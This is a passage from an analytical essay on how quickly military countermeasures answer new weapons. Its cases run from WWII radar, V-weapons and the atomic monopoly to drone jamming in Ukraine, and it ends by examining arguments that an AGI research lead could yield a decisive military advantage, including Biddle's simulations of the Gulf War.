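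The figure for July exceeds 100 because aircraft could sight the same boat twice. The radar was not the only cause of the rise in 1943. Summer days are longer, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had ordered crews to cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with anti-aircraft guns. The order was itself a countermeasure, and it made the boats easier to find.

The Metox may also have received some undeserved credit. In *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, the US Navy analysts Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike found little sign that such receivers helped U-boats near Trinidad. They suggested that the searchlight attacks had frightened crews in the Bay into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and that the Metox gave them the confidence to surface at night again.

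The Germans were slow to work out what the new radar was. One captain reported on 7 March 1943 that the enemy had a new kind of radar and that the Metox was useless. The Luftwaffe had already recovered a 10-centimetre set from a bomber shot down over Rotterdam in February, but the submarine command did not make the connection until September. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a US Navy history based on decrypted German messages, traces the false leads month by month.

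German technicians initially guessed that the radar pulses had become inaudible, and added a visual indicator to the Metox. Some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean happened to be using inaudible pulses, so the indicator seemed to work for a couple of months. The Germans next suspected infrared detection, and crews covered their boats with special paint, which McCue says made them easier to see on radar. In August the command banned the Metox because it believed aircraft were homing on the strong radio waves the device gave off, as a British prisoner had falsely confirmed.

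The Germans then introduced the Naxos, a receiver for the right wavelength. McCue considers it marginally effective by October 1943. According to OP-20-G, an improved antenna made it useful in February 1944, while Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective receivers to April 1944. The response therefore took between 8 and 14 months, and for about 7 of those months the Germans didn't know what they were trying to counter.

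Staying underwater worked sooner. Sightings collapsed about six months after the new radar appeared, because Dönitz had ordered crews to surface as little as possible. This saved submarines, but they were slow underwater and lost time they could have spent hunting ships. Sternhell and Thorndike judge that they achieved very little this way.

The Naxos also had the unplanned effect of leading several Allied squadrons to switch off their radars, which were still far better than searching by eye. They did so because aircrews overestimated the device. Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that it reduced night sightings in the Bay by at most 69 percent, and sightings overall by perhaps 25 to 50 percent, but the aircrews thought it was much more effective than that.

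McCue estimated that, over the whole contest, one side or the other made an important change about every five months, and that the benefit of a change typically vanished within one or two months. Neither German receiver reached the fleet that quickly, so changed habits must have caused much of the decline. The statistics are weak, however. They cover only two years and two new British radars, and the evidence for a five-month cycle narrowly fails the usual test of significance.

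McCue's conclusion does not depend on those statistics. McCue argues that military planners sometimes commit a fallacy by rejecting an innovation because an enemy will eventually counter it, since "a sequence of temporary advantages" can be as useful as a permanent one. White made a similar point in 1943, when he said that Allied success in the radio war depended entirely on developing new equipment faster than the enemy. McCue's argument is a serious problem for the skeptics, because all four of their premises could be true of each individual Allied radar and the German navy could still lose the campaign.

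### Flying bombs and rockets

Germany's two long-range weapons of 1944 reached Britain within three months of each other, and British intelligence understood both in advance. Jones's group had performance figures for the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft, before Christmas 1943, and American engineers used them to design new aiming equipment and fuses for anti-aircraft guns. Even with seven or eight months' warning, the defences were barely ready when the attacks began in June 1944. The batteries with the best American radar later shot down about 85 percent of the V-1s they engaged.

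The V-2 was a ballistic missile that fell on its target faster than sound. Jones's group had predicted its weight, warhead and other main characteristics to within 10 percent, but this didn't help anyone stop one in flight. Allied engineers planned radio countermeasures, but these came to nothing, according to Price (1985) in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*. The most useful action was the British bombing of the test site at Peenemünde in August 1943, before the rocket was ready, which in Jones's view delayed it by several months. V-2s fell from September 1944 until March 1945, when the Allied advance forced out the launch crews.

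The V-2 had little effect on the outcome of World War II because each one carried only about a ton of explosive. Once armed with nuclear warheads, ballistic missiles became the central weapon of the Cold War.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

McNamara's 1967 speech on the action-reaction phenomenon was mainly about defences against such missiles. He announced a limited American system to stop a small Chinese attack, but argued against a large one to stop a Soviet attack. He said the Soviet Union could defeat a large system by sending more warheads or dummies than the United States had interceptors. He also admitted that Washington had built more missiles than it needed in the early 1960s because it was reacting to the force Moscow could build, which was larger than the one Moscow built at the time.

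American engineers were already preparing an answer to Soviet defences, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which allows one missile to release several warheads towards different targets. The Soviet Union had begun building interceptor sites around Moscow in the early 1960s. American analysts also worried about a second network near Tallinn, which turned out to be for use against aircraft. The United States fielded its first MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Moscow system entered service at about the same time with 64 interceptors, while a single American submarine could carry about 160 warheads on its 16 missiles.

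The response time was roughly zero, because the countermeasure and the defence had each taken most of a decade to build and the Americans could watch the defence being constructed. In 1972 the two governments agreed by treaty to limit missile defences to two small sites each. The Americans kept their MIRVs, and the Soviet Union fielded its own a few years later. MIRVs were only partly a reaction to missile defences, since they also let a military hit more targets with each missile.

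Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at the RAND Corporation, thought the idea of an action-reaction arms race was wrong. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts were usually too low, whereas they should have been too high if exaggerated fears had been driving the American build-up. In that essay and its sequel, he also showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen in real terms while Soviet forces were growing.

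Wohlstetter's evidence is about budgets and missile numbers and doesn't address the exchange between interceptors and MIRVs. But he found that the United States underestimated a visible Soviet build-up for years and let its own spending fall, so skeptics can't take a prompt reaction for granted. The lagging side in an AGI race might also misjudge what it faced.

### The atomic monopoly

For four years, the United States had a weapon that its main rival could neither match nor stop. It bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until 29 August 1949, even though the Soviet project had the highest priority and a stolen American design. Several more years passed before Soviet bombers could seriously threaten American cities. The bomb gave the Soviet Union a means of retaliation, but neither country had found a defence against atomic attack.

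The monopoly did not bring dominance, partly because the United States had very few bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), a history of American nuclear planning, gives the stockpile as 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. None was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 aircraft could carry the bombs.

The Soviet army was another reason. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to prevent Soviet troops from advancing quickly into western Europe. Stalin had already blockaded Berlin in 1948 despite the American bomb.

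American leaders also had little wish to start another war, and they thought they had more time than they did. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government can miss its chance to exploit a rival's temporary weakness if it doesn't know when that weakness will end.

Skeptics take this case as evidence that even an extraordinary weapon is hard to turn into political control. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win its everyday disputes. Proponents can reply that a state with a few dozen unassembled bombs is a poor model for a state with AGI, which might produce its new weapons in large numbers and be more willing to use them. They can also point to Japan, which had no countermeasure and announced its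 surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, though the Soviet Union had also entered the war against it during those nine days.

The case favours the proponents on timing, because the Soviet Union, a determined and well-informed great power, needed four years just to test an atomic bomb of its own. It also favours the skeptics on how much a leading side can do in four years, but this evidence is weaker because the United States never tried to conquer its rival.

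### Response times and missing cases

| Weapon or method | First serious use or fielding | Countermeasure | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein beams | August 1940 | Jamming | About zero, after 2 months' warning |
| X-Gerät target marking | November 1940 | Corrected jamming | About 2 months |
| Y-Gerät target marking | Early 1941 | Jamming | Zero, after several months' warning |
| Night bombing of Britain | September 1940 | Radar-guided night fighters | About 7 months |
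| German radar guidance of night fighters | Early 1941 | Window | About 30 months, including 20 of deliberate delay |
| Window | July 1943 | Modified radars and new tactics | About 5 months |
| 1.5-metre airborne radar with searchlight | June 1942 | Metox receiver | 3 to 6 months |
| 10-centimetre airborne radar | February 1943 | Staying submerged | About 6 months |
| 10-centimetre airborne radar | February 1943 | Naxos receiver | 8 to 14 months |
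| V-1 flying bomb | June 1944 | Radar-directed guns and fighters | Under 3 months, after 7 to 8 months' warning |
| V-2 rocket | September 1944 | None in flight | None in over 6 months of attacks |
| Moscow missile defence | About 1970 | MIRVs | About zero, after most of a decade's preparation |
| American atomic bomb | August 1945 | No defence; Soviet bomb tested in 1949 | None; 4 years to a rival bomb |

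This table is weak evidence that countermeasures usually arrive within a year. Nearly all the wartime cases come from one very long war, and a wartime response time can be recorded only if the war lasts long enough for someone to field the countermeasure. Suppose every countermeasure takes a year, half of all wars last two months and the other half last three years. A historian who collected only the wars in which a countermeasure appeared would find that it had always come before the end, even though half of all wars had ended without one.

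Real short wars are missing in the same way. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, the American campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 were so brief that US forces finished them with the weapons they had started with. The omission is also systematic, because a weapon that wins quickly shortens the war. The cases that most weaken the skeptics' argument are therefore the least likely to produce a response time.

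The opponents in the table were also close to equal. Germany began the war ahead of Britain in radar technology, and when it fell behind, it had thousands of scientists to assign to the problem. Japan, a more worrying comparison for a lagging side, never came close to catching up. Its forces took little interest in radar before the war in Europe began, and its army and navy then ran separate programmes that barely cooperated.

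The historical record is also somewhat biased against defenders. Designers who expect an easy countermeasure may abandon a weapon before anyone hears of it, so historians can't count it as a success for the defense. But historians would learn little from these cases about the weapons that matter most here, which are the ones good enough to end a war before the other side can respond.

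## Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by December 2026 both armies had gone through several countermeasure cycles with the same few kinds of drone. The most common is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a vehicle or a soldier. Drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties around the front line, according to *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn. Russia also sends larger drones against Ukrainian cities.

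### Jamming and changes of frequency

An FPV drone usually depends on one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video it sends back. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, reports that most command links in 2023 used frequencies near 868 or 915 megahertz. Russian troops blocked them with portable jammers. A jammer beside the target has an advantage because the drone gets closer to it than to the pilot. If both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's when the drone is 500 metres from the jammer and 5 kilometres from the pilot.

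By 2025 the drones' command links used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Spreading a jammer's power over those 900 megahertz, instead of the 50 around the old frequencies, would cut its range against drones to about a quarter of what it was. An army can compensate with more jammers, but Molloy reports that coverage along the front still has gaps.

Ukrainian programmers had meanwhile adapted two hobbyist programs that run on a drone's radio receiver and flight controller. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how the adapted software, which came into wide use in spring 2024, encrypts commands and changes channel automatically, so a jammer set to one channel loses the drone when it switches to another. Units could install the software on the cheap parts they already had.

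Russian forces then switched to jamming the video. Schwennesen explains in *Eyewitness to war* that analogue video is easy to find and overpower because it takes up a wide band at fairly high power. The video signal is also weakest when the drone is furthest from the pilot, usually just before it strikes. Ukrainian engineers moved the video above 7 gigahertz, or hid it among satellite signals at 10 to 12 gigahertz. Digital video resists jamming better, but it costs more and reaches the pilot later, and a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make the pilot miss.

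### Fibre-optic control

A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024. According to Molloy, Ukrainian engineers had reproduced the technique a week later.

Producing the drones in quantity took much longer. Russia first used them at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region, where the troops relied on a single supply route. In *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, Sutea (2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio, and that the drones helped make its position there unsustainable. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine caught up in fibre-optic drones only around mid-2025.

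The cable's spool adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable catches on trees. In the woods of Kursk, pilots had to fly so slowly that soldiers could hit the drones with shotguns. Armies also use radar and microphones to detect drones that send no radio signals. They hang nets over supply roads, and the nets can stop a drone no matter how its pilot controls it.

These defences have not stopped the drones from spreading. By September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia was also expanding its use of a fixed-wing, cable-guided model in November.

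### Onboard guidance and relayed control

Another way to defeat jamming is to let software on the drone finish the attack. With Ukraine's TFL-1 system, a person chooses the target and the drone can continue on its own if jamming cuts the connection. A jammer that protects only the last few hundred metres then can't stop the attack by cutting the link, and the drone doesn't have to carry a spool of optical fibre. Jamming can still work if it cuts the link before the pilot has found a target.

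Jamming over Kyiv stops long-range attack drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio control, but autonomous ones still get through, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

Russia has also restored long-range radio control of its drones. In early February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals Russian forces were using. By September, Russian drones near Kyiv were relaying commands and video from one aircraft to the next (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). Jamming one connection may achieve little, because the signal can take another route. A RAND researcher told Moroziuk that this kind of networking was 15-year-old consumer technology, and the hard part was making it work over long distances between moving aircraft.

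### Interceptor drones and jet engines

Shooting down a drone works no matter how it navigates. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone for the first time. Interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $5,000 have since become a major part of Ukraine's air defence. Mick Ryan of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Russian crews soon responded by flying higher, painting their drones to make them harder to see and making sudden evasive turns.

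Interceptors did best against the propeller-driven Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Radars, microphones and cameras tracked each Geran, and the interceptor steered itself for the last part of the chase, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026). Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, but Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95 percent, as Rushton (2026) reports in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

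Russia received its first jet-powered Geran in early 2025. It flew at 300 to 350 kilometres per hour, against 150 to 180 for the propeller version. An interceptor with a top speed of 300 kilometres per hour could easily overtake the propeller version but not a jet flying at 350. It could attack the jet head-on, but the two aircraft would approach each other at about 180 metres per second, leaving little time to correct an error. According to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, gun crews on the ground may have as little as six seconds to react instead of about a minute.

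Russia used five times as many jet-powered drones in July 2026 as in June. Ukraine shot down about 55 percent of the 2,730 launched in September. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent, as Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. These figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in making the defence look effective.

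If the interception rate in May was between Molloy's 92 percent and Rushton's 95, 375 to 600 drones got through that month. In September about 1,230 jet drones got through, even though Russia launched little more than a third as many. If Ukraine intercepted 80 percent of them, Russia would need to launch about 6,150 jet drones a month to get that many through, roughly twice what Ukrainian intelligence thought it was producing in August.

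The improvement has relied partly on expensive weapons. F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet drones that Ukraine shoots down, and Drapatyi said air-to-air missiles were in short supply. In *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, Vivdych (2026) reports an Institute for the Study of War assessment that Russia may also have found a way to get drones past some of the microphones by having them approach silently at the end of the flight.

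### How long a turn takes

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the US research organisation CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. An article by CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites both his conclusion and that of the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who estimated that a cycle typically took a few months and sometimes a few weeks.

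*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports longer estimates from specialists who take apart captured Russian weapons at a Ukrainian Defence Ministry institution. They said an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. The estimates differ largely because they measure different things.

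| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | A drone manufacturer, in Schwennesen and colleagues | Small revisions to a firm's own products |
| A few weeks | Kirichenko, in CEPA | Quick changes, such as new radio frequencies |
| 4 to 6 weeks | Molloy | Major modifications to Ukrainian long-range drones |
| 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett, in CEPA | Development of new drones and defences |
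| 2 to 3 months | Laichter | Further modifications to Russian long-range drones |
| 4 to 6 months | Laichter | Development of an effective countermeasure |
| 6 months | Schwennesen and colleagues | Average innovation cycle, according to one maker of naval drones |

None of these figures measures the time until a new device is in use across the front, which is closer to the response time defined earlier. The dated cases suggest this often takes longer. Russia took about 5 months to go from the first documented fibre-optic drone to large-scale use, and Ukraine took about 15 months to catch up. Russia took about 7 months to replace Starlink. Ukraine reached an 80 percent interception rate against jet drones about 22 months after Russia received the first one, but only 5 months after Russia began using them heavily.

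Soldiers responded much faster when they only had to swap one part. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began advancing in fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian units fitted many drones with thermal cameras, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to 4 at the end. The cameras may not explain the whole decline, since Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded that month.

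If the specialists' figures are right, a countermeasure takes five months and a new modification appears every two and a half months, so two more modifications will have appeared by the time the first countermeasure is ready. In the simple model at the start, where each new weapon needs its own countermeasure, Ukraine would always be exposed.

Ukraine's defences have nevertheless kept working because they have several layers, and most modifications defeat only one. In October the specialists were studying a sensor from a Russian drone that may let the drone navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. If the sensor works, satellite jamming will be less useful, but the drone will still be vulnerable to interceptors. A jet engine makes interception harder but doesn't protect navigation from jamming.

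### Speed and scale

Observers often describe Ukraine as the faster inventor and Russia as the side that mass-produces proven ideas. Schwennesen compares Ukraine to a scalpel and Russia to a sledgehammer. One Ukrainian engineer said of the Russians, "They will just send ten more drones to finish the job."

The history of the fibre-optic drone fits this description. A Ukrainian company built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, so enough for a range of 10 kilometres would have cost $20,000. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. The jet drones fit too. A Ukrainian military spokesperson credited the Russians with knowing "how to scale" (Mukhina, 2026, *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*).

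There are also clear exceptions. In 2023, before Ukraine's new radio software came into wide use, a Russian firm saw the need for an encrypted radio link and later developed one that worked well. Russian procurement officials derided the link at first, and the army kept using poorly configured civilian radios. Ukraine also mass-produces FPV drones, 4.5 million of them in 2025 by Molloy's count.

Neither developing a weapon quickly nor using it in large numbers was enough on its own. Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone in a week, but this did little for its troops in Kursk because it took more than a year to produce enough of them. Russia launched a record number of drones in May 2026, but nearly all failed because Ukraine had a good countermeasure in large numbers.

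### What sets the pace

A lack of new ideas has rarely held back drone development. The cable-guided drone became practical once cable was cheaper, and the relay network used an old principle. Shortages of components are a more common constraint. By late 2025 Ukraine made only about a quarter of its own flight controllers, motors and thermal imagers, and both Ukraine and Russia buy heavily from Chinese manufacturers. Foreign services can also fail suddenly. Russia lost access to Starlink in February, and restrictions on US satellite services in October exposed Ukraine's dependence on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

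Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine underuses $25 billion to $40 billion of defence production capacity because it lacks capital. Training takes time. In *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (Moroziuk, 2026), machine-gunners near Kyiv say that judging how far ahead of a drone to aim takes repeated practice.

Feedback from combat is probably Ukraine's greatest strength. Engineers serve in or alongside front-line units, so they can learn within days that a design has failed. Without it, developers can easily be wrong. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* that eight Ukrainian firms said in the winter of 2025–26 that their interceptors were ready for jet drones, and that combat showed they were not.

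So far, AI's effect on the drones is clearer than its effect on how quickly they are developed. Meduza reports that self-steering made interceptors much more effective and reduced the skill their operators needed. Horowitz and colleagues describe the advantages of onboard guidance for attack drones but give no hit rates with and without it. Schwennesen and colleagues report that technicians at the front use AI language tools to solve configuration problems, which presumably saves some time. But none of the estimates in the table separates out AI's contribution, so they cannot show whether AI has shortened the cycle.

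### Evidence for each view

Skeptics can point out that neither army has kept a technical advantage for long in almost five years of war. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington as saying, "Any advantage you get is temporary." Countermeasures have been useful even after the enemy found a way around them. Ukraine's interceptors pushed Russia towards jet drones that cost several times as much as the propeller version, and the first jet model had a shorter range and a smaller warhead.

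Proponents can point to the effects weapons had before countermeasures arrived. Fibre-optic drones helped drive Ukraine out of Kursk, and no later countermeasure reversed that. Jet drones and ballistic missiles have made 2026 the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022. Horowitz and colleagues credit Ukraine's own recent territorial gains to fielding drones faster than Russia could counter them, which they say has opened "a narrow but real window of opportunity".

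The war is a weak test of what a large lead in research would do, because neither side has had one. Both use similar commercial parts and study each other's wreckage, and Russian engineers have recovered Ukraine's radio software for their own use. Ukrainian engineers could copy the fibre-optic drone in a week because they understood how it worked.

A 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia came closer to an unequal contest. According to Schwennesen, a small team of Ukrainian drone operators wreaked havoc on armoured units from a British brigade and an Estonian division. But analysts at the Modern War Institute warned against drawing broad conclusions from the exercise, partly because it involved far fewer drones than a real front line. The Ukrainians' advantage also came largely from experience, which their opponents could start gaining once the exercise ended.

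## The argument that AGI-driven research would outrun adaptation

In Ukraine, two armies with similar technology have kept answering each other's drones. People who expect AGI to bring a lasting military advantage have a less equal contest in mind, in which one side's research runs far ahead of the other's. Their argument has five steps:

1. AGI multiplies the research labour available to the leading side.
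2. More research labour shortens weapons development.
3. The leading side keeps its results to itself.
4. Its new weapons arrive before the lagging side has countered the old ones.
5. The leading side can use the resulting gap to win a war, or to get its way by threatening one.

AI already multiplies research labour in software. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Weapons also need mechanical design. Pimpale considers automating that work more speculative, and accepts that development would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments, however capable the AI became.

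The lagging side may have AGI too, so the fourth step does not follow from the first three alone. Countermeasures are often easier to develop than weapons, so the leading side's research has to be far enough ahead to make up for that.

### How a short lead could be worth decades

The military value of a lead depends on how much progress it contains. If research runs k times as fast as it used to, a lead of L years contains kL years of progress at the old pace. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses this idea to argue that one project could pull decisively ahead even without a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to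 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress would fit into a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months.

A lead like this requires secrecy. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. If a spy needs a year to obtain a design and research is running at 20 times the old pace, the design arrives 20 years out of date by the old standard. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project would.

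Kokotajlo later acknowledged a flaw in the argument: a lead measured in years shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has 300 unpublished results and its rivals produce 100 a year, which puts them three years behind. If AI lets the rivals produce 1,000 a year, they can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the laboratory would need 3,000 unpublished results. Unless the leader also adds to its secrets much faster, a tenfold speedup in research leaves it with the same advantage and a tenth of the time to use it, rather than turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one.

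### How capable the AI has to be

The mildest version of the argument does not need AGI. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a report from the US think tank SCSP, predicts that a force able to improve its equipment and methods overnight would crush an opponent that takes years to buy new weapons. That is plausible, but such an opponent barely adapts, whereas Russia and Ukraine both modify their drones within months.

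Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI can do most programming and nearly all routine office work, without necessarily being superintelligent. In this scenario, the United States and China both have such AI, but one has a better version. That country's engineers get more done, so it answers countermeasures faster than its rival can produce them. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into a decisive advantage.

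*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) puts more weight on cost. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 to counter each dollar the attacker spends. If AI let the leading side build the interceptor for $100,000 while its rival's missile still cost $1 million, the countermeasure would cost the leading side only 10 cents for each dollar its rival spent.

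A hundredfold price cut is a lot to expect. In the accounts of two American rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be between a third and a half of what they were. Any further savings would have to come from production and components. Some components could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut in the cost of military hardware, which would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile.

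In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes far more capable AI. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft soon after that. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown scientific limits and many kinds of friction could slow progress, but argues that the leading side would not need godlike technology to win.

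Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to fast-track all future military innovation, and compare a country that alone possessed it to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Sole possession is a stronger assumption than a lead of a year or two. They also expect rivals to try to prevent sole possession, so their argument is partly a prediction about sabotage.

In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, imagines the whole countermeasure cycle taking place within a battle. AGI systems would study what is failing, reprogram themselves and fight perhaps ten times better by the end of the first day. Victory might then depend on the enemy's AGI failing to keep up. Software can change that quickly, but each side would still be using the drones and missiles it had already built. Lacey thinks both sides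 might run out of them before either could win decisively.

| Version | AI it assumes | Lead or time involved |
|---|---|---|
| SCSP | No AGI | Overnight changes against a procurement cycle of several years |
| Pimpale | Does most programming and routine office work | 2 to 5 years of building after gaining a large enough AI lead |
| Kokotajlo | Speeds up progress 10 to 100 times | A lead of about 4 months to 3 years |
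| Situational Awareness | Superintelligence | A lead of 1 to 3 years, or months in a fast takeoff |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superintelligence | Sole possession, for an unstated time |
| Small Wars Journal | AGI that improves itself | Hours |

### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. According to *Situational Awareness*, the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, although an attacker normally wants three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender.

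The ground war lasted 100 hours. The Coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks, or about 100 for every tank the Coalition lost. Aschenbrenner attributes this disparity to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights with a longer range at night and in dust storms.

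Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The comparison is stronger for a three-year lead. If a century of progress took a decade, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of progress at the normal pace, but a one-year lead would equal only 10. For a one-year lead to match the Gulf War, progress would have to be at least 20 times faster than normal.

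Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be enough in a fast takeoff, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. The first superintelligence might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, before its owner had built many new weapons.

### Iraqi mistakes

The political scientist Stephen Biddle explains the same war differently in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He agrees that the Coalition's losses were astonishingly low, counting 240 dead among 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war. But the US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they mostly fought in tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights that let the Army's M1A1 tanks see heat through dust and darkness. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s had also almost always lost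 mock battles against opponents simulating the T-72, a tank that Iraq's best units used.

Biddle also disagrees with Aschenbrenner about the relative size of the two forces. The Coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, although the two sides had about equal numbers in some of the most one-sided battles.

In Biddle's view, the Coalition's losses were so low because skilled troops with advanced weapons fought an army that made basic mistakes. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stood out on the flat desert, and American shells went through them. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn of the attack. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty when American ground forces arrived.

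Biddle tested this explanation with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting. In the real battle, a smaller American force destroyed a Republican Guard brigade and lost only one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The simulations repeated the battle with Iraqi mistakes corrected or American advantages removed.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks and no warning | 2 |
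| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks only | 39 |
| Neither | Exposed tanks and no warning | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, even though American technology and skill had not changed. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Both corrections were simple countermeasures that Iraq had available but did not use against the most advanced army in the world. One was to dig positions properly, and the other was to send a radio message that could have been one word long.

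### What proponents can reply

The simulations also contain good evidence for Aschenbrenner's side. Warning the Iraqi defenders of the attack raised the number of vehicles they destroyed from 16 to 39 when the Americans had no thermal sights, but made almost no difference when the Americans had them. Biddle concludes that the more advanced an attacker's technology is, the closer to perfect the defence has to be.

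An army facing weapons 30 years ahead of its own might have to get ten things right instead of two. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get both of the two right 81 percent of the time, but all ten only 35 percent. It might also not know what the ten things were. Western armies had known for decades how to dig in a tank, but no army would have practised defending against a weapon that an AI had invented a month earlier.

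Proponents can add that AGI might supply skill as well as weapons. If the leading side's AI planned operations and spotted enemy errors better than human officers could, that side would have both better weapons and greater skill, a combination Biddle found very powerful. Weisiger doubts that this would go smoothly, because today's AI combines impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning, and a newly deployed military AGI could have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

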